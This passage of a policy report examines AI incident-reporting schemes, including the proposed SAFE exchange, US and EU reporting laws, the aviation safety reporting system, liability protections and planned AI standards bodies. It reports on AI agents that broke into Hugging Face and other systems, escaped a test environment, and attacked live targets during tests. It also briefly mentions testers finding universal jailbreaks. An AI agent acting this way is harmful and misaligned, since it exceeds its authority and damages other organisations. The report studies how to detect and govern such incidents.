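The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most detailed proposal for an exchange to run most of this procedure. Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the alliance published the proposal on 4 August.

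Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that SAFE would be open to developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control. The list does not include ordinary users or affected people.

Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report cases in which an AI system gets into or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to. They would also report some near misses. A company would have to report a case even if it had believed the target was simulated. This clause closely fits what Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that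 a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

Members would have to keep the prompts, a trace of what the agent did, the tools it called, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around an agent, which can observe everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Keeping such records on a large scale seems feasible, because Uber runs a tool that reconstructs what caused an agent's actions, which it has given to the alliance, on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But the records will often contain customers' private data and working passwords, so members would have to remove or replace those before sending anything to SAFE.

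Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report the draft's deadlines. Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a member discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's system and finds credible evidence that customers' data was exposed.

| Deadline | What the member must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations | From Monday 7 December |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about the credible exposure | Thursday 10 December |
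| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report | Friday 11 December |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | Wednesday 6 January 2027 |
| 90 days | Give an update on the repair | Sunday 7 March 2027 |

Small differences in wording change these dates. If the member found the break-in on Monday but had no credible sign of exposed data until Wednesday, it would have until Saturday 12 December to tell customers. Deadlines counted in business days also run longer over holidays, so a member that discovered an incident on Wednesday 23 December could wait a week, until the 30th, to send its first report.

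July's events show a larger gap, which is that SAFE's deadlines start only when a company discovers its part in an incident, however late that is. OpenAI would easily have met the early deadlines, since it told Hugging Face within a day or so of discovering its part, but the attack had ended a week before that discovery. The duty to report near misses might have helped more, if OpenAI had been a member and had recognised its agents' behaviour in May as a near miss.

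Once SAFE had the reports, it would look for controls that kept failing and recommend better ones. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and sample configurations. A small company would find these more useful than an account of someone else's accident, because its engineers could use them the same day.

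### Objections to SAFE and its current status

The most serious objection is that the developers with the most relevant incidents are missing from the alliance. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledged that several big companies had not signed and said the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of others.

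This does not answer the objection, because hundreds of smaller members can't report what happens inside OpenAI's test environments. They could report being attacked, as Hugging Face did, but a victim often can't tell whose agent attacked it.

Tech.eu also reports doubts about whether members would share anything with their rivals. Weatherford conceded that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, and said success depended on the participants. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, had told Axios in August that there was "very little pushback". The draft offers companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose, so their willingness to share won't really be tested until a member has something embarrassing to report.

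Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who is also a pilot, raised two further objections in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He feared that organisations close to the founders would enter the pilot phase first, and that by the time others joined, the definitions and working habits would be settled and the early members would hold most of the evidence. He wanted fair access for other countries from the start, and a role for public institutions such as the OECD in shaping the definitions, though not a veto or a right to read confidential reports. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling the findings. That would prevent Nvidia from running the exchange by itself, but would not give organisations such as a hospital in Kenya a place in the pilot phase.

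Accascina also objected to the draft's approach to disclosure. The draft makes the 30-day public report subject to security, legal and investigative limits, and a company's lawyers can probably use one of those to withhold most things. He proposed that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks but not decide alone. This rule is sensible and would take only a few lines to add.

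A reader, Justin Philip Flores, asked what leverage an exchange could have when developers choose what to reveal. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. The reply is fair but modest, because a record of what companies choose to submit could also make the risks seem smaller than they are.

SAFE is still a proposal. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and in October the alliance was still vetting applicants. There is no public record yet of a company meeting or missing one of its deadlines.

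### Duties to report in law

As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. American states have since added their own requirements. The table shows the requirements as of 5 December 2026.

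| Measure | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Adopted, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest |
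| Senator Warner's bill | Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics, if they wish | None | Not law |

If the incident of 7 December met California's definition, the developer would have to report it by 22 December, eleven days after SAFE's first deadline. It would not have to report the incident to New York, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force. If a developer discovered an incident on Monday 4 January, New York's deadline would be Thursday 7 January. Both states can fine developers that fail to report, up to $1 million for a first violation, whereas SAFE's draft relies on members to honor their commitments.

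In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 73, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities instead. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot counted as high-risk, the chain might therefore report an overdose to a national authority while the model's developer reported the same event to the AI Office.

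How a reporting law defines an incident matters more than its deadline for reporting one. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fell below the threshold in California's law. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would set a much lower threshold. It would define a "safety incident" as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. Many near misses would count, since nobody has to be hurt. NIST would have 180 days to publish examples of what "materially increases" means.

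The break-in would very likely have qualified under Warner's definition, and it clearly fits SAFE's list. But Warner's bill makes reporting voluntary, and SAFE binds only companies that choose to join. Of the three, only California's law could have required a developer to report anything.

The bill contains good ideas for running a database. NIST would give all reports about one incident a single identifier and record whether the causes lay in the system, in how a company deployed it or in how people used it, including misuse. It would prioritize critical infrastructure, severe harm and widely used systems. NIST would have to consult the developer or provider before publishing details of a safety incident, which should catch mistakes but would also let the company argue for softer wording. The bill does not include individual users among those who may submit reports, whereas California's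 system accepts reports from members of the public.

Warner's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

A company that operates in several jurisdictions may soon have to describe one incident on several official forms. FLARE-AI doesn't solve this, because Longpre and colleagues designed it for coordination rather than legal compliance, and it doesn't format reports for particular regulators. If a researcher reports an incident through it, anyone else who has a duty to report that incident must still do so.

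### Duplicates, floods and dead ends

Suppose 40 customers report the same wrong dose, and one of the later reports shows that the error also occurs in Spanish. If the hub opens 40 cases, the developer receives 40 requests and may start ignoring them. If the hub keeps only the first report, it loses the information about Spanish. It is better to link all 40 reports to one case and keep their details, as the bird-strike reports suggest. Several open cases with the same model, version and symptom suggest that the hub is not linking duplicates.

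Sending one report to many recipients can also create duplicates. Each FLARE-AI report has its own identifier, so a developer and a coordinator can tell that they have the same report. But if two people independently report the same flaw, their reports get different identifiers, and someone has to notice the match.

Large numbers of weak reports are harder to manage, and AI tools that search for flaws are making them more likely. To address this, Warner's bill would require NIST to plan a reform of the national database of software flaws and to start using AI to describe new entries. It would also require a multi-stakeholder review of whether existing reporting processes can handle the volume.

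A flood of worthless reports can hide serious ones. Suppose a hub gets 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are serious. A quick screen catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passes 10% of the others, so staff read 116 reports and find 18 serious flaws. Now suppose automated tools add 9,000 worthless reports. The same screen passes 1,016 reports, still including 18 serious ones. If staff can read only 116 of them, picked at random, they will find about two serious flaws.

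The hub would see warning signs before it knew what it had missed: its backlog would grow, first replies would take longer, and staff would confirm a smaller share of the reports they read. Requiring steps to reproduce each flaw would remove many weak reports, but it would also shut out people who know only the harm, such as a customer whose father is in hospital. The hub could apply the requirement to researchers and companies and exempt people who report an injury.

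The third failure is that a report reaches no one able to act on it. It may sit in a general inbox, or concern an open model that nobody maintains any more. A developer's support staff may receive it and not know which engineer to call. Public databases have a similar problem. Wei and Heim note that these databases lack the commitment from industry and government needed to get the reported problems fixed, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, come from civil society.

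Such cases are easy to overlook because the hub may see only an automatic reply, or a report that passes between two companies three times without anyone trying to reproduce the fault. To check for this, the hub can send every member's contact a clearly labelled practice report twice a year and time how long it takes to get an answer from someone with the power to change the product. If nobody replies within two working days, the hub should ask for a different contact before it has to report a real overdose.

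## Protecting members and researchers who share information

Members can answer a practice report freely because they admit nothing by doing so. A real report is riskier. If the pharmacy tells the hub that its staff had switched off a filter before a customer took an overdose, the customer's lawyer will want to read the report, and so will a regulator deciding on a fine. Rival pharmacies may tell their own customers, and newspapers could publish the story. A report on an unrepaired flaw can also help an attacker.

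### Why sensible members stay silent

Within companies, security staff often want to share information quickly because it helps them defend their systems, while lawyers worry about liability. David Anderson, a security officer at the travel company Travel + Leisure, called this a "major tension" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. Sometimes the lawyers never hear of the problem. Eric Fourrier, who runs the security company GitGuardian, argues in an interview summarised in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) that fear of blame leads people to hide mistakes.

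Even members who wish each other well have a reason to stay silent. Suppose a hub has ten members with one incident each. A member that reports its incident loses 3 units, mostly through legal risk, and each of the nine others gains 1 because it can avoid the same mistake. If everyone reports, each member gains 9 and loses 3, for a net gain of 6. A member that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 9. If nobody else reports, a member gets 0 by staying silent and loses 3 by reporting. Silence is better by 3 whatever the others do, so all ten stay silent and gain nothing, when they could have gained 60 in total.

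The table shows what one member gets under different rules.

| Rule | Others all report: member reports | Others all report: member stays silent | Nobody else reports: member reports | Nobody else reports: member stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| Legal protection cuts the cost from 3 to 1 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Only contributors see reports | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
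| Legal protection, and only contributors see reports | 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A fine of 20, with a 20% chance of being caught | 6 | 5 | −3 | −4 |

Legal protection makes reporting less harmful to a member, but a protected member is still better off by 1 staying silent. Protection would change the decision only if members also got something for reporting, such as help from the hub's engineers. If that help were worth 1.5, a protected member would gain 0.5 by reporting, while an unprotected one would still lose 1.5.

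Letting only contributors read the hub's reports works better once the hub is running. Without legal protection, a member gains by contributing only if at least four others do. With fewer, it is safer to wait, so the hub may never get started. Legal protection lowers the number to two, which suggests that founders should begin with a few companies that promise to report together. The restriction may also shut out small members that have had no incidents to report, and others may send in worthless reports to qualify. Urgent warnings should go to everyone, because patients should not suffer when their hospital fails to file a report.

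Mandatory reporting works if the expected penalty for not reporting exceeds the cost of reporting. If reporting costs 3 units and the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine has to be more than 15. Near misses are much harder to detect because nobody has been hurt and nobody complains. If the chance of being caught were 2%, the fine would have to exceed 150. Companies can also satisfy the law with a report that gives the other members very little information, or dispute when the reporting period began. Manufacturers already face this second problem under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026. They have to define when they became aware of an exploited flaw, as Help Net Security notes.

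### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation found a way to encourage people to report safety problems. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding with air traffic control. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), their company told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

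The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more if somebody other than the regulator received the reports. The FAA therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA has run it since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

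1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form. One strip of the form identifies the sender.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached.
3. If the report is unclear, analysts can use the strip to contact the sender. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
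4. Analysts delete any other details that could identify the sender or the people named in the report.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes its findings for the whole industry.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act if it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar records. Even then, a pilot will avoid a fine or a suspended licence if she can use the returned strip to prove that she reported the event to NASA within 10 days, normally counted from the violation. The FAA may still record a violation. To qualify, she must have acted inadvertently and have had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show she is unfit to fly.

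In terms of the ten-member example, the waiver gives the report's author a private benefit. A pilot who has made a mistake is usually better off reporting it, whereas most legal protection is only meant to keep a report from making things worse for its author.

ASRS also restricts who reads the reports. Its analysts include retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, but NASA does not allow them to have continuing employment with the FAA or an airline. This is a fairly good way to find analysts who know aviation but are independent of the regulator and the airlines. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

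People have sent more than 2.3 million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including over 106,000 in 2023. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In its own anniversary newsletter, NASA credits ASRS with a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions during critical phases of flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

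The figures can't show how common a hazard is, because they depend on who chooses to report. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. There may be more of these pilots, they may know the system better, or they may value the waiver more, so sending 18 times as many reports doesn't mean they make 18 times as many mistakes. Similarly, reports of near collisions could double because flying became more dangerous or because pilots became more willing to admit what happened. NASA also can't ask the sender any questions after it has returned the strip.

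An AI hub could copy most of this procedure, but removing names would protect its members less. Thousands of pilots might have made the mistake described in an anonymous report, while only a few companies build the most capable models. An account of 700 agents attacking a website that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI however carefully an analyst edited it. The hub could wait until it had several similar cases and publish them together, but this would delay the warning.

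The waiver is also hard to copy. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it can suspend their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, so an engineer who reports a near miss has less to fear from the government than from an employer. A hub would need its members to promise not to punish staff who report, and to keep that promise when a report embarrasses them.

### Confidentiality and liability

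The simplest legal tool is a confidentiality agreement. Computer security specialists use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels in which red is for named recipients only, amber is for an organisation and those of its clients who need the information, green is for a trusted community and clear is for anyone. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the labels have no legal force and describes two failures from one week in October. Details of one flaw reached a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. A contract could impose a penalty for such leaks, but it can't make the information secret again, and it generally doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents.

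Confidential warnings can also favour whoever gets them first. In 2014, a few companies had early notice of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. They advertised that they were already safe while the organisations that distribute Linux were caught unprepared. A hub that warned its largest members first would invite complaints of similar favouritism.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", though CISA is also the government's cybersecurity agency) gives stronger protection. It protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government, and it exempts that information from public records requests, according to Mollenkamp, in *Lawmakers sound alarm over lapsed cybersecurity law*. The law also preserves lawyer-client privilege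 and overrides conflicting state law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

These protections apply only if what a company shares, and how it shares it, meet the law's conditions, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns companies to check both. For an AI hub, the bigger gap is in which subjects the protections cover. A report that an agent has broken into a server should be easy to describe as information about a cyber threat, but a report that a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose probably isn't, because it involves no attack.

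The law is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, six days from now, under Congress's latest extension. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and again briefly in 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns at the same time.

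It is unclear how much a lapse in the protections matters. The October 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on information sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively, which it did. A longer lapse, or one that began just after an embarrassing incident, would be a better test.

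Competition law creates a different problem for a hub whose members are rivals. If three developers agree not to release their next models until they have fixed a shared flaw, they may be acting responsibly, but they have also agreed to restrict what they sell. The 2015 law's exemption covers cybersecurity, so it might not help if the flaw concerned medical advice. A hub can reduce the risk by having members report to its staff instead of to each other, and by keeping prices and release dates off the agenda.

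### Safe harbours for researchers

Outside researchers face more risk than members do, because they often test systems without the owner's permission. A company could accuse them of hacking or of breaking its terms of use, and few of them can afford a long lawsuit. It could also end their research without going to court by closing their accounts.

A safe harbour is a promise that a researcher who acts within stated rules won't be punished for it. The US Justice Department made a limited promise of this kind in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. K&L Gates notes that any administration can revise the policy, and that it doesn't stop companies from suing or affect state hacking laws. Testing whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups differently may not count as "security research" under the policy.

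Federal agencies must also publish rules for people who find flaws in their systems, under CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. The rules are meant to encourage researchers to report a flaw early enough for the agency to fix it before the public learns of it.

AI developers can fill some of these gaps themselves. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to provide legal and technical safe harbours by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. At least two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published promises of legal protection for people who follow their rules when looking for security flaws. The number of developers that offer protection depends heavily on how it is defined, because a developer that protects people who probe its website may not protect people who try to get dangerous answers out of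 its model. A developer that promises not to sue may also still close a researcher's account.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. Someone who tests the pharmacy's chatbot may need promises from the pharmacy, the developer and perhaps the company that hosts the service. A hub could solve this by putting one standard promise in its membership terms. Researchers would have to use their own accounts, stop if they came across other people's data and allow a fixed time for repairs before publishing. In return, no member could sue them or close their accounts. This would be a small commitment for members compared with most of a hub's other requirements.

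### The AI sharing centre and ANCHOR-CI

The US government has tried several times to build channels for sharing information. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in a sector such as water or finance use ISACs to exchange warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector.

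By February 2026, the centre existed only as a draft memo passing between agencies, and Nick Andersen, then the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity, had no launch date to offer. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. He also wanted the centre to be good enough that the industry wouldn't feel the need to build a parallel one, though the SAFE draft looks a lot like one.

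It has also become less clear who would lead such a centre. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends making CISA the lead agency for protecting AI companies. But in November CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

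In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security also abolished a channel that worked, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had let operators of infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines discuss threats privately with officials. After it was abolished, the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cybersecurity working group's findings until the legal protections returned, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). This is some of the clearest evidence that protection changes behaviour, although the sector lost its meetings with officials at the same time.

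CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on 1 July 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, for regions, for problems that cross sectors and for industries that span several sectors. The last type could suit AI developers, who have no sector of their own. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that the government has exempted the councils from the law on open meetings and that CISA appoints their members. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives.

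ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protection that companies valued in CIPAC. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the old protection let executives discuss incidents in a group without exposing their companies to regulators or competition law. FDD says the new body preserves CIPAC's "legal protections", but it seems to mean the closed meetings, which keep the public out but don't stop a regulator who attends from acting on what a company admits. The system also runs for only two years at a time, which worried an official at the water sector's ISAC quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

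### GOLD EAGLE

GOLD EAGLE is the newest of the government's channels and the only one built around AI. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under an executive order that President Trump signed in June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily. It is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that AI tools now find. The platform collects reports, checks that the flaws are real, merges duplicates and ranks what is left. It then sends selected flaws to an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, through which researchers and vendors arrange repairs.

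The clearinghouse should reduce duplicate work. If 30 banks scan the same open-source program, it can spare 29 of them the effort. A White House official described this as a main aim in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The government did not name the participating companies, but WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, has said that it takes part and will pass on what its members need (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*). Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first.

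GOLD EAGLE deals with flaws that AI finds, not harm that AI does. It would suit the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's software, but not the agents' escape from their test environment or the pharmacy's wrong dose. Companies should also keep reporting active attacks through the existing channels, as Wiley Rein advises in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

It is also uncertain what protection companies get. Industry groups told Congress that the programme would be at risk without the 2015 law. K&L Gates adds that the protections could require companies to share with the federal government, and a report sent through a university-run platform may not count. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that such doubts could make companies hesitate to share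 information, especially about a flaw that has no fix yet.

### What older sharing centres achieved

ISACs date from the 1990s, when the Clinton administration called for them. They gave companies somewhere to talk, but many were still reluctant to discuss their weaknesses, often for legal reasons, according to Bloomberg Government. The 2015 law was meant to fix this. Wiley Rein, whose clients include many of the companies concerned, reports that sharing increased over the following decade. It cites the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone networks, in which companies and the FBI worked together and passed information to 80 other countries.

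The record suggests that a hub can exist for years before its members share much with it, and that legal protection helps. The evidence on how much harm the centres prevented is weaker, because most of the praise comes from members, officials and their lawyers, and other things changed in the same decade, including the number of attacks. The centres also vary in quality. In 2022, a council of industry advisers to CISA found that some sectors could contribute much more than others to national work on risk.

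In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, which develop AI, had signed their own information-sharing agreement. It covers vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to misuse or steal a model; and capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which was part of SAFE in October.

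The agreement does little for outsiders. Hugging Face did not sign it, so it had no right under the agreement to a warning in July. A pharmacy is not a party either, and a wrong dose from its chatbot would hardly count as large-scale harm.

### The case against protection

Any protection that makes a company more willing to share information with a hub can also keep that information from people the company has harmed. The pharmacy's customer needs to know about the missing filter to win compensation. If the pharmacy can report that fact to the hub and then declare it confidential, the hub helps the pharmacy resist the customer's claim. Closed meetings and exemptions from public records laws similarly stop journalists and voters from learning what officials knew.

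Protection can also weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm, so accidents might increase even if the hub receives excellent reports. In the earlier cost example, a $50,000 fix saved the developer $150,000 in expected payments to victims. If secrecy meant that victims could prove their case less than a third of the time, the fix would save the developer less than it cost, and a developer that cared only about money would not make it.

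The best partial answer is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The customer could not demand the pharmacy's letter to the hub, but could still obtain the chatbot's logs and question the employee who switched off the filter. ASRS works much like this, since the FAA can't use a pilot's report but can use any other evidence. It also leaves every existing duty to report in place. An AI hub could copy ASRS's other limits and exclude crimes, deliberate violations and companies that keep making the same mistake. ASRS also excludes accidents, so an AI hub that copied this limit would fully protect a report of a near miss but not a report of an overdose.

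None of this helps a customer who doesn't know to look for a problem. Someone who took the wrong dose may blame the illness or the medicine and never ask for the logs. Any company that wants protection should therefore first have to tell the people it may have harmed, in enough detail for them to see a doctor and, if they wish, a lawyer. Some companies would rather stay silent than accept that condition, and the hub would lose their reports. Where someone has been hurt, that loss is probably acceptable, because the law can compel those reports and the hub can reserve its promises of secrecy for the near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

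## Setting standards and checking compliance

The reports that reach a hub show which controls keep failing. If several pharmacies have switched off the same filter, a rule can require dosing chatbots to run one, but it will change little unless somebody checks compliance. A rule affects a company's behaviour through a written standard, a test, an audit, a finding and a consequence. A company that controls one of these can often make the others ineffective.

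### From a written standard to a consequence

Whoever decides how many questions a compliance test contains can loosen the standard a good deal without changing its wording. Suppose a dosing chatbot may give a wrong dose in at most one answer in 1,000. If the test has only 100 questions, as the pharmacy's did after the repair, a chatbot with ten times the permitted error rate would still get a perfect score 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chatbot meets the standard, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

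An auditor then checks whether the company ran the test properly, on the version that customers use, and whether the filter stayed on for the rest of the year. Audits usually examine a company's controls rather than the model, so a company can pass with a poor control that works as designed. Someone must then decide whether the auditor's findings amount to a breach and who should be told. A breach may lead to a fine, the loss of a certificate or no penalty.

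Standards also go out of date, so the power to revise them matters almost as much as the power to write them. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, gave an example on a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). At the start of 2025, testers at Britain's AI security institute could find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past a model's safeguards, within minutes. By February 2026, they needed seven to ten hours for the latest models. A rule that models must resist for one hour would have been demanding at the start of 2025 but trivial by February 2026.

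The table shows who would control each link under three models.

| Link | Industry alone (the planned SAFA) | Industry under a public agency (FINRA) | Competing private verifiers (Fathom's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The founding developers, through SAFA | FINRA writes rules and the SEC approves most of them | The state sets the outcomes |
| Test | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA too | FINRA's examiners | The verifier |
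| Audit | Auditors whom SAFA certifies | FINRA's examiners and each firm's own accountants | The verifier, which the state authorises |
| Finding | Not settled | A FINRA panel, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | The verifier grants or refuses a certificate |
| Consequence | None announced | A fine, suspension or expulsion | Weaker legal protection, dearer insurance or lost sales |

### Industry alone: the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

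Leading developers already write their own safety rules. Clare counted 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage the risks of its most capable models. These frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the practices they recommend. SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would replace some of this variety with common rules. Its tasks would include spelling out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made.

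SAFA still appears to be a plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported the clearest first-hand statement on 15 September, in which OpenAI described work on a standards body, not the opening of one. The name and the hoped-for launch around the end of the year come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month. Several other outlets repeated that report, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

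The founders did not initially want to do this alone. According to Li's article on Wallstreetcn, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

SAFA would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation, so developers left out of the first round could fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore be setting the rule for when their competitors must submit to evaluation. This may be unavoidable in the first year, since the founders know the most about what their models can do, but it is a good reason to let outsiders set the threshold.

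The reported candidates for SAFA's senior posts show how hard it will be to find people who are both expert and independent. For chief executive, chair and similar roles, the working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre, CAISI. Some of the candidates had not been approached. If appointed, Barnes would need to stay out of deciding whether METR qualified as an auditor, and Christiano would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

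The larger gap is in enforcement. SAFA could expel a member or withdraw an auditor's certificate, but unless a law or contract prevented it, an expelled developer could go on selling the same model. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution. This doubt is reasonable, because the same three companies founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023 with similar aims.

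SAFA's main advantage is speed. Three companies that agree can adopt a common format for incident reports in a few months, and an imperfect format that they all use would be more useful than a better one stuck in Congress. This argument works for definitions and formats but is much weaker for any standard that would require a founder to delay a profitable release.

### How FINRA works

SAFA's founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but FINRA's authority depends on features that SAFA lacks. The first is compulsory membership. Under American law, almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must join, so FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and authority over more than 600,000 people who work for them.

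FINRA's members pay for it through fees, and it writes rules for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets, publishes most proposed rules for comment and decides whether to approve them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement staff bring charges. A hearing panel normally has one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA. FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber those from the industry.

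In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. But an appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Firms pay because FINRA will otherwise suspend them, and a suspended firm can't trade. A voluntary AI body that copied FINRA's schedule of fines would have no such threat to enforce them.

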